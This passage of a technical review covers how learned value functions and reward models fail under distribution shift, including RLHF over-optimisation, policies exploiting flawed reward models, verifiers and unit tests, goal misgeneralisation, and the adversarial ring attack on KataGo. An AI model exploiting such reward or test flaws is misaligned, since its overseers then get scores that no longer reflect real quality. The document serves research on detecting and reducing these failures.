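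Many published results avoid the problem by running candidate policies in the real environment. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses earlier work on unreported tuning of this kind, which showed that an algorithm's apparent performance depends on how many such trials its designers run. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets an explicit limit on real interactions. Its method starts with several policies trained offline and decides which to keep training as those interactions are used up.

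### Low error and high regret

Even if testers could measure error on $P$ perfectly, they would still need to know how low it has to be before an agent can safely act on the learned function. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) studies this question for reward models. Its argument applies directly to value functions in one-step tasks, where an action's value is its expected reward.

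Regret is scaled so that the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has 1. The error of a learned reward $\hat{R}$ is its average absolute difference from the true reward $R$ on the training distribution, divided by the range of $R$. A training distribution is safe for an error $\epsilon$ and a regret $L$ if optimising any reward model with an error of at most $\epsilon$ gives a policy with regret below $L$.

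The good news is that if $P$ gives every state and action some probability, a low enough error guarantees low regret. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a sufficient condition:

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\operatorname{range} J}{\operatorname{range} R} \cdot p_{\min} \cdot L,$$

where $J$ is the expected return of a policy and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that $P$ gives to any state and action. This limit is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the best possible.

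This bound is hard to verify when $p_{\min}$, the probability of the rarest action, is small. The range of returns is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the range of rewards, so $\epsilon$ must be below $0.71 \times p_{\min} \times L$ even in the most favourable case. If $p_{\min}$ is one in a million and the designers want regret below $L = 0.1$, $\epsilon$ must be below 0.00000007. A validation split would need about 42 million examples to establish this with 95% confidence, even if the reward model made no error on any of them.

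For any fixed error $\epsilon$, some data distributions allow high regret. The proof starts with a bad policy whose states and actions have total probability below $\epsilon$ under the data distribution $P$. It then constructs a reward model that is correct everywhere else but gives that policy's actions the highest reward. Because these actions are rare in the data, the average error stays below $\epsilon$, but the bad policy is optimal under the learned reward.

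Suppose there are two actions. The good one has a reward of 1 and makes up 99.99% of the data, and the bad one has a reward of 0 and makes up 0.01%. A reward model that is correct on the good action but assigns 1.01 to the bad one has an average error of about 0.0001. An agent that maximises this learned reward always takes the bad action, so its regret is 1.

In some tasks, no training distribution is safe. If there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies, and no two of them share a state-action pair, then any training distribution must assign a total probability of $\epsilon$ or less to the state-action pairs of at least one of them, however the designers collect their data. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a thousand such policies are enough. Having that many is plausible when the number of possible actions is very large.

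Regularisation limits the damage but does not remove it. A common method subtracts $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between the new policy and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In a one-step task, the best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat{R}(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the reference policy produced the data in the two-action example, and $\lambda = 0.1$. A rating of 1.01 for the bad action now does almost no harm, but a rating of 2.14 makes the agent take it about 90% of the time. The higher rating only doubles the average error, to about 0.0002. With $\lambda = 1$, the rating must be about 12.4 for the same effect, and the average error is 0.0012. If the bad action's probability is instead one in a million and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the rating needed rises only to 2.6, and the average error is less than 0.000003.

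Fluri and colleagues prove general versions of this result, including one for reward models trained on human comparisons. They also give an exact test of whether a distribution is safe when there is no regularisation, but the test requires the true reward function.

These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model with low error exists, not that training is likely to produce it. Fluri et al. acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case. Still, the danger is greater than with an arbitrary rare error, because the agent maximises the learned reward.

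### When held-out scores are a useful guide

Despite these limits, held-out scores often help designers choose between models. In the experiments by Li and colleagues described earlier, validation TD error was useful for choosing a regulariser while the agent was learning. Three features of that setting probably made this possible. The agent kept collecting new data, so the validation distribution followed its behaviour. All the candidates used the same basic algorithm, and Fujimoto and colleagues found Bellman error informative under that condition. The candidates also shared a replay buffer, which kept their TD errors comparable.

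The method becomes unreliable when any of these conditions fails. An offline agent does not collect data on its new behaviour, and candidates from different algorithms may have different biases. A high validation TD error may also come from the TD-overfitting that Preston Fu and colleagues studied, in which case stronger regularisation may not be the best response.

For models that predict fixed labels, there is strong evidence that held-out accuracy often tracks accuracy under shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated over 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, on pairs of test sets. They rescaled the accuracies and fitted a straight line to each pair. These figures show how much of the variation in accuracy under shift the line explained:

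| Shift | Number of models | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a newly collected version | 1,060 | 99.7% |
| ImageNet to a newly collected version | 219 | 99.6% |
| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 98.4% |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 88.1% |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, other models | 63 | 53.6% |

Training for longer, adding data or changing a model's settings usually moved it along the line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy under shift. In these cases, the model with the best held-out score would usually also do well under shift compared with the others. Designers could not tell from that score how accurate the model would be under shift, because accuracy there was often much lower and depended on the particular shift.

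This can be reconciled with D'Amour and colleagues' findings because the two studies compared different sets of models. Miller and colleagues' models ranged from poor to excellent, so a line could explain nearly all the variation and still leave differences of a point or two between models with similar scores. D'Amour and colleagues looked only at models with almost identical scores. Validation can be useful for rejecting weak models but unreliable for choosing between the best few, which is often the choice designers face.

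The pattern also fails for some shifts. When Miller and colleagues tested models that detect tumours in tissue samples, those with 95% accuracy on hospitals seen in training scored from about 50% to 95% on a new one. The task had two possible answers, so the worst models did no better than guessing. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The pattern was also weak when they added a simple kind of random noise to the CIFAR-10 images.

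*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu et al., 2024) shows that models with higher held-out accuracy can have lower accuracy under shift if the training labels are noisy and the inputs contain many irrelevant features. A model can use those features to fit the noise, and this may do little harm until a shift changes the features.

Value functions often learn under similar conditions, because returns are noisy and images contain much that is irrelevant to reward. But Sanyal and colleagues proved their result for linear classifiers, and Miller and colleagues did not test value functions, so neither study establishes how often a critic's held-out error tracks its error under shift.

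## Reward models and value models for language models

Chatbot developers face value errors on a large scale. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so they train a reward model to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. As training raises the scores, the language model's answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from.

### Scores for answers, partial answers and steps

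A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simplest description of this as reinforcement learning, the prompt is the state $s$, the whole answer is one action $a$, and the episode then ends. Nothing follows the action, so the return is just the reward:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}(r \mid s,a).$$

A reward model that estimates the expected reward of an answer is an action-value function, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An answer's expected reward doesn't depend on which policy generated it, so only the distribution of answers changes when the policy does. The targets stay fixed, and errors can't spread through bootstrapping.

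A token-level critic treats each token as an action and the prompt plus all tokens generated so far as the state. It estimates $V(s)$, the expected final reward if the current policy continues from state $s$.

A process reward model scores whether each step of a solution is correct, while the value of a state is the probability that the language model will solve the problem from there. If a correct step reduces a problem to an integral that the language model solves in 10% of its attempts, a good process reward model gives the step a score near 1, but the value of the resulting state is 0.1. A mistaken step can also lead to a state with a high value, if the language model usually goes back and corrects the mistake.

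### From preference pairs to a new policy

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. This initial policy writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one. The reward model $R$ then learns from the pairs. For a preferred answer $a_w$ and a rejected answer $a_l$, the standard loss is

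$$\log\big(1 + e^{R(s,a_l) - R(s,a_w)}\big).$$

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the reward model gives the human choice a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the preference pairs determine action values up to a constant for each prompt, which is enough to rank the answers to that prompt.

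Developers hold back some of the pairs and measure the reward model's accuracy, the share of these pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score (guessing would give 50%). They then use PPO or a similar algorithm to raise the policy's average score, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

The last stage changes the distribution of answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines a reward-model generalisation gap as the difference in prediction quality between the training distribution and the optimised policy's answers. This is the gap from $P$ to $Q$ again, except that here the optimisation itself produces $Q$. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. This may barely reduce accuracy on ordinary pairs, but optimisation favours answers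 that apologise, even when no apology is needed. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls.

### How over-optimisation grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on the rest. Then they optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

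They optimised in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. (This takes a maximum over imperfect estimates, so it has the upward bias described earlier.) With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

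Here $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ sets how fast they fade. Gao and colleagues fitted both separately for each method. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they extended the experiments to 60,000.

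Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline came later. With PPO, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the proxy's size. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 pairs, below which proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

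The gold model is a convenient but imperfect substitute for human judges. It has the same kind of architecture as the proxies, so its scores may be easier for them to learn than human judgements. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they want.

### Which part is overfitting?

Some of the gap between proxy and gold scores would exist without distribution shift. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with variances of 1 and 0.25. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores then raises the gold score, on average, by 80% as much as the proxy score. But it never lowers the average gold score, so Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a proxy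 might keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the shape of the curves, and noise with a different distribution could also produce a fall.

Overfitting could be one source of the noise. Gao and colleagues found that training a proxy for four passes over the same pairs instead of one didn't change the gold score, whereas one pass over four times as many pairs improved it substantially. Extra passes should have worsened any harmful memorisation, so it was probably not important here. The benefit of more data is harder to interpret, because a larger sample averages out chance patterns but also contains more of the rare answers that optimisation later makes common.

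Ackermann and colleagues give a theoretical reason why part of the gap is not overfitting. Unlimited data from the initial policy would lead to whichever reward model the network can represent that has the lowest expected loss on that policy's answers. Once the policy has changed, a different reward model would usually be better. The argument assumes that the network can't represent human preferences exactly. If it could, unlimited data would determine the ranking of every answer, because a language model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. With realistic amounts of data, very unlikely answers are effectively not covered.

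Their proposed fix uses importance weighting to adapt the reward model to the current policy's answers without collecting new pairs. On a summarisation task, it raised the win rate against reference answers from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%. This is weaker evidence for their diagnosis than it seems, because they raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous stage's policy. In a comparison with one run per method, the KL change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

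A direct test would measure the reward model's accuracy on its training pairs, on fresh pairs from the initial policy, and on fresh pairs from the optimised policy, with the same judge labelling all three. A drop between the first two sets would suggest overfitting. A drop between the last two could be misgeneralisation, or the optimised policy's pairs might be harder to rank. To tell which, the testers would need a second reward model trained on pairs from the optimised policy.

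Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, report figures that allow a similar comparison, though for the initial policy. They trained reward models on different mixtures of that policy's own answers and ready-made answers from UltraFeedback, a public data set. A larger reward model played the part of the human judge. They measured accuracy on prompts they had kept out of reward-model training:

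| Training prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

The accuracy of the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback falls by 17.5 points when it is tested on the policy's answers. Training on those answers recovers 7.3 points, so that part of the drop is avoidable error due to shift, or misgeneralisation. The other 10.2 points remain even for the reward model trained on the right distribution, which suggests that the policy's answers are harder to tell apart. Overfitting can't explain the drop, because both accuracies were measured on held-out prompts.

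### Does benchmark accuracy predict a good policy?

Many developers download a reward model instead of training one, and choose it by its accuracy on a public benchmark, which may mislead them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, scores on the widely used RewardBench correlated negatively with results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Malik and colleagues also used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The correlation between benchmark score and performance on this test was 0.87.

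The benchmark was much less informative for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that the benchmark could identify poor ones, but that reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some top-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different family of language models than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of only about 1.8 from the initial policy, whereas PPO can move much further, so it makes sense that a fixed set of answers predicts best-of-16 results better than PPO results. Malik and colleagues also reported each policy's best checkpoint, which would hide any later decline from over-optimisation.

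A reward model's accuracy can fail to predict results even without misgeneralisation. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still make training slow if its scores are too close together. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with equal probability. Policy-gradient training, which includes PPO, raises the probability of the better answer at a rate proportional to the difference in scores. This rate is 50 times as high with scores of 1 and 0 as with 0.51 and 0.49, though both reward models are perfectly accurate. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the average variance of the scores on the initial policy's answers. Cutting $v$ by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time 10 times as long.

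In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the variance of the scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass of training. Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers had a correlation of −0.51 with that improvement. This negative correlation should be read with some caution, because it comes from six reward models, one of which was deliberately made perfectly accurate but with scores that barely varied. An average of accuracy and variance had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where the true reward could level off or fall. Reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's own answers tended to cause over-optimisation, as the misgeneralisation account predicts.

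Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, add that some errors in a reward model are harmless and a few help. Suppose a policy gives probability 0.01 to an excellent answer with reward 1, 0.30 to a mediocre one with reward 0.8, and 0.69 to bad ones with reward −1. Its average reward is −0.44. In their simplest model, training raises each answer's logit at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the average. The rate is 0.014 for the excellent answer and 0.37 for the mediocre one, so the policy can settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1 would avoid this.

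Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They tested how well the reward models' accuracy predicted the language models' improvement, using both ordinary accuracy and a version that ignores errors unlikely to affect training, such as ranking an answer too high when it still scores below the policy's average. The adjusted version usually predicted improvement better, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models match individual users' preferences, reports similarly modest rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-$n$ results and 0.37 with PPO results. The two older benchmarks in its comparison reached at most 0.14.

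A reward model's benchmark score does not always predict how a policy trained with it will behave. *R-Align* (2026) used two language models with similar benchmark accuracy as judges to train the same policy. The reward rose steadily under both, but the policy kept improving with one judge and collapsed with the other. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a reward model of 7 billion weights tended to produce longer and longer answers, while answer lengths were much more stable with one of 72 billion. It concludes that a reward model's susceptibility to this kind of exploitation matters more than its RewardBench score. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends testing the trained policy with measures independent of the reward model that trained it.

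### Critics that miss the important step

Token-level critics can fail even on answers from the policy they are learning to evaluate. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (*VinePPO*, 2024) checked critics on mathematics problems, where the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They got a nearly exact value for each partial solution by having the policy finish it 256 times and counting the correct answers.

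The critics explained 70% to 90% of the variation in returns, a good score on a standard measure. But when Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point, for most of training the critics picked the best one about as often as random choice would. Both can be true because a critic can explain most of the variation by separating easy problems from hard ones, but improving the policy also requires it to rank the steps within a problem.

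PPO's critic made larger errors towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorisation there, while later steps are more varied, but they didn't test this directly. When they replaced the critic with the average result of nine fresh continuations from each step, the policy reached higher accuracy and matched PPO's best result in as little as a third of the time.

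Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call a related failure value flattening. The true chance of success often jumps or drops sharply at one step, while the critic's estimate barely moves. *TPPO* (2026) gives an example in which the value fell but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036. Yizhuo Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the targets. When only the final answer earns a reward $R$ and there is no discounting, every token in an answer has the same target. If $v_t$ is the estimate at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average over all $T$ tokens, the loss is

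$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

The last term penalises any change in the estimates within an answer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the true values would still minimise the expected loss, so this penalty can't be the whole explanation. It matters when the critic has seen only one or a few outcomes from each state, as is normal with long answers. Neighbouring tokens also produce nearly identical updates, so a long answer provides much less information than the same number of independent examples would. The successive Go positions in AlphaGo's first data set had the same problem.

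Yizhuo Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three well-separated positions per answer. This reduced its squared error by 36% at a point 30% of the way through the answer, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%, and led to better policies. Value flattening doesn't fit the definition of misgeneralisation, since the critic is already wrong on the current policy's answers. It also differs from ordinary overfitting, because the estimates vary too little rather than too much.

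### Search with an unreliable guide

Learned scores can also guide a search for solutions. The language model proposes several next steps, the search keeps the partial solutions that a scoring network rates highest, and the process repeats. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this with generating many complete solutions. They used process reward models and outcome value models as scoring networks. An outcome value model estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of the final solutions was correct.

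With one final solution, search was clearly better, by over 20 percentage points for process reward models on one set of problems. But its advantage shrank as the number of solutions grew, and with 32 it did worse, mainly because the scoring network discarded every partial solution that could have succeeded. Such mistakes accounted for 77% to 89% of the failures in searches guided by value models. Adding more candidates often helped little and sometimes worsened the results.

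To test unfamiliar problems, they left one difficulty level out of training. The table shows how far search fell behind independent solutions when each method produced 32:

| Problems | Value model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4, included in training | 19.3 points | 43.8 points |
| Level 4, left out | 25.8 points | 46.1 points |
| Level 5, included in training | 23.9 points | 37.8 points |
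| Level 5, left out | 32.8 points | 39.1 points |

Searches with value models lost another 6.5 to 8.9 points when a level was left out of training, while those with process reward models lost only 1.3 to 2.3. Most of the total loss was already present on levels included in training, so misgeneralisation worsened the problem but did not create it. Some of the extra loss may come from the language model that proposed the steps, because its training left out the same level.

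*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that process reward models guided search much less efficiently than estimates from repeated continuations. It also reported that a scoring network picked a correct answer much less often than the candidates included one.

### What verifiable rewards solve

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on code. This reward is not learned, so it cannot overfit or misgeneralise, and the program applies the same rule to familiar and unfamiliar answers. The rule can still be wrong. Shang and colleagues point out that mathematics checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread an answer's format, and that unit tests never cover everything a program should do. A policy can exploit these flaws too, but they are mistakes in the specification, so more varied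 training data for a reward model would not fix them.

A verifiable reward also doesn't show which steps deserve credit. Kazemnejad and colleagues studied critics that had exact final rewards but still estimated the value of partial solutions poorly. Some algorithms avoid a critic by comparing each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt, but they give every token in an answer the same credit. Sampling new continuations from partial solutions assigns credit more precisely but takes more computation.

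Learned scores are still needed where no program can check the result, as with summaries, advice and most conversation. They are also useful for search on new mathematics problems, which lack the known answers used to compute rewards in training.

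## Detecting and reducing misgeneralisation

More data from the training distribution rarely fixes misgeneralisation, so designers have to train on different data or detect the error some other way. Some methods add training situations in which the intended goal and its proxies diverge. Others examine a trained function for signs that it relies on the wrong feature.

### Breaking the correlation in training

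The most direct fix is to add training situations in which the proxy no longer predicts reward. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin appeared in a random place instead of at the end of the level. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels made the agents run past the coin much less often, and higher percentages reduced this further. They separately counted agents that died or got stuck, so these failures did not inflate the measured rate of goal misgeneralisation.

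The incentive behind this change is weak. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it in half of the levels with random placement. If those levels make up 2% of training, the agent misses only 1% of the available reward. In CoinRun, a loss of roughly this size was evidently enough to change what the agents learned.

Other tasks need more levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested agents in three small grid worlds. In the corner task, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. In the dish task, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the chest task, the mouse collected keys to open chests. With ordinary training, agents pursued the intended goal only when enough levels separated it from the proxy. The threshold was about 10% of levels in the corner and chest tasks and about 1% in the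 dish task.

Breaking one correlation can leave a similar one in place. Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents with the cheese at a random spot within a region at the top right, using a larger region for each successive agent. Moving the cheese by a few cells means an agent can't rely on going to the exact corner, but it can still learn to go to the top right. The agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

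Designers also have to know what to vary. The original CoinRun levels differed in layout, enemies and obstacles, but the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent could succeed by learning to go there rather than to the coin.

### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Minimax regret training automates part of the search for useful levels. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, the policy's regret there is

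$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training in effect minimises average regret over a fixed distribution of levels. Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the lowest regret when an adversary chooses the distribution $\Lambda$ to make that regret as high as possible:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

An agent in the coin corridor that starts in cell 5 and always moves right has a regret of 0 when the coin is in cell 10. When the coin is in cell 2, its regret is 0.81, because the best policy earns 0.81 and the agent earns nothing. If the coin is in cell 2 in one training level out of a thousand, the average regret is only about 0.0008. But an adversary would put the coin in cell 2 every time, and the regret would stay at 0.81 until the agent learned to move left.

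*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a general version of this contrast. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of training levels separates the proxy from the goal, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the others. Its average loss is therefore at most $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is no larger than $\epsilon$, training that can stop at any policy within $\epsilon$ of the best can stop at this proxy-pursuing policy.

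A policy scores well under minimax regret only if its loss is small on every level. If the policy receives the whole level as input, the best policy has a regret of 0 on every level. A policy within $\epsilon$ of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most $\epsilon$ on every level, and on any mixture of levels it meets later. This guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen.

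The adversary has to maximise regret, not just minimise return. If it only minimised return, it could choose a corridor where a solid wall blocks the coin. Every policy earns 0 there, so the agent would learn nothing. The regret in that corridor is also 0, so a regret-maximising adversary has no reason to choose it.

Practical methods only approximate this scheme, and the study tested two of them. Prioritised level replay stores levels with high estimated regret and looks for new ones in the ordinary training distribution. ACCEL does the same but also randomly edits the stored levels. To estimate regret, both methods need the best possible return on a level. The study either used the highest return achieved on that level so far or computed the exact value with a graph algorithm, which would be impossible in most real tasks.

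In the corner task, every version of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of the underlying levels separated the goal from the proxy, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three tasks even at the lowest nonzero share tested, one level in 100,000. When the underlying distribution contained no such levels, ACCEL could succeed only if its edits could create them, which meant the designer had already built the missing variation into the editing tool.

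The practical regret estimate failed in the chest task, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The revealing levels had ten keys and only three chests, so agents rarely got a high return on them by chance. Suppose an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one. If it now opens one on average, its estimated regret is 0 instead of 2, so the adversary discards a level the agent needs.

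Minimax regret training doesn't require anyone to identify the proxy in advance, but it needs a simulator that can produce levels that expose the proxy, and a reward that is correct on those levels. A reward model that misgeneralises would not meet the second requirement.

### KataGo and the ring attack

In a game, an opponent can act as the adversary. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates the probability of winning, and a tree search uses both to choose a move. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move.

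The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which it then captured. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against it. With ten million visits, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary is not good at Go in general, and amateurs can beat it.

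The fault was in KataGo's value function. In a typical loss, it put KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture. Its predictions were much more accurate when KataGo played itself. It had learned from self-play, and it misjudged positions that self-play rarely or never reached.

A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then used the same attack without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. So the weakness covers a class of positions that people can recognise and set up.

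In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The adversary's win rate dropped steadily, and it won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even with that network using only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against networks trained on these positions, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits, still by capturing rings.

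Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- Seeded self-play. They attacked later KataGo networks, after the share of games that started from attack positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent.
- Repeated rounds. They trained KataGo against the adversary and then the adversary against KataGo, nine times over.
- A different network. They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local rule for whether stones are safe, which would fail on large rings.

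They then trained new adversaries against each defence:

| Defence | New adversary's method | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded self-play, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Seeded self-play, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Seeded self-play, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
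| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The new "gift" attack gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, which later revives a dead group of the adversary's stones. The vision transformer's defeat suggests that convolution does not cause the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently.

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and further training did not help it. But at 512 visits, the adversary won 81% of games against a version of KataGo that had already learned to beat every adversary from the earlier rounds.

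The new ring attacks differed from the old ones in the size and location of the ring and in the stones inside it. People find all of these variations about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had seen many ring positions but few kinds of ring, and what it learned about those kinds did not carry over to the rest.

If we treat each kind of attack as one example, this looks like overfitting to a small sample. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Building such a collection would take a lot of computing, because in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

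### Changing one feature at a time

An intervention test changes one feature of a situation and holds the rest fixed. The tester then compares the change in the function's estimate with the change in the true value. In the coin corridor, with the agent in cell 5, moving the coin from cell 10 to cell 2 raises the true value from 0.66 to 0.81. Function A uses the distance to the coin, and its estimate rises by the same amount. Function B ignores the coin, so its estimate stays the same, and this one pair of situations is enough to reveal the error.

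The tester needs to know the true value, or at least how well the agent performs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured agents' performance on 122 versions of one maze, in which the walls and the mouse's starting point stayed the same and only the cheese moved. A map of the results showed which cheese positions each agent could cope with. Agents coped with more positions if they were trained with more advanced methods or with a larger share of revealing levels. Such a map is more useful than a single score because it shows how far the cheese can be from the corner before an agent can no longer be trusted.

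A value function can be correct after one intervention on a feature and wrong after another. The formula $0.9^{c-x-1}$, where $c$ is the coin's position and $x$ the agent's, is correct when the coin moves from cell 10 to cell 8 and the agent is in cell 5. If the coin moves to cell 2 and the agent stays in cell 5, the formula gives 1.52, which is more than the coin is worth. Combinations of features are even harder to test thoroughly. With ten features that each take two values, there are ten ways to change one feature but 1,024 combinations.

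Interventions can also create inputs that would never arise in use. Wang and colleagues discuss another group's attack, which made KataGo play badly by adding two stones to the board. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, and the extra stones implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move. A failure on such an input may reveal something about the network, but it is weak evidence of how the program would play in real games.

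Testers should report results for each kind of shift separately and keep some kinds out of training. If Tseng and colleagues had tested their nine-round defence only on adversaries from earlier rounds, it would have looked almost secure.

### Comparing several models

When nobody knows which feature to vary, disagreement between models can reveal inputs whose values the training data did not determine. If some critics learn A and others learn B, their estimates match when the coin is in cell 10 but differ when it is in cell 2. Designers can send such inputs to a person or lower the estimates, as pessimistic value methods do.

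Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this idea on reward models for language models. They pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models. They did this for three tasks and three model sizes. On held-out summaries, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of just 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as a policy was trained against one of them.

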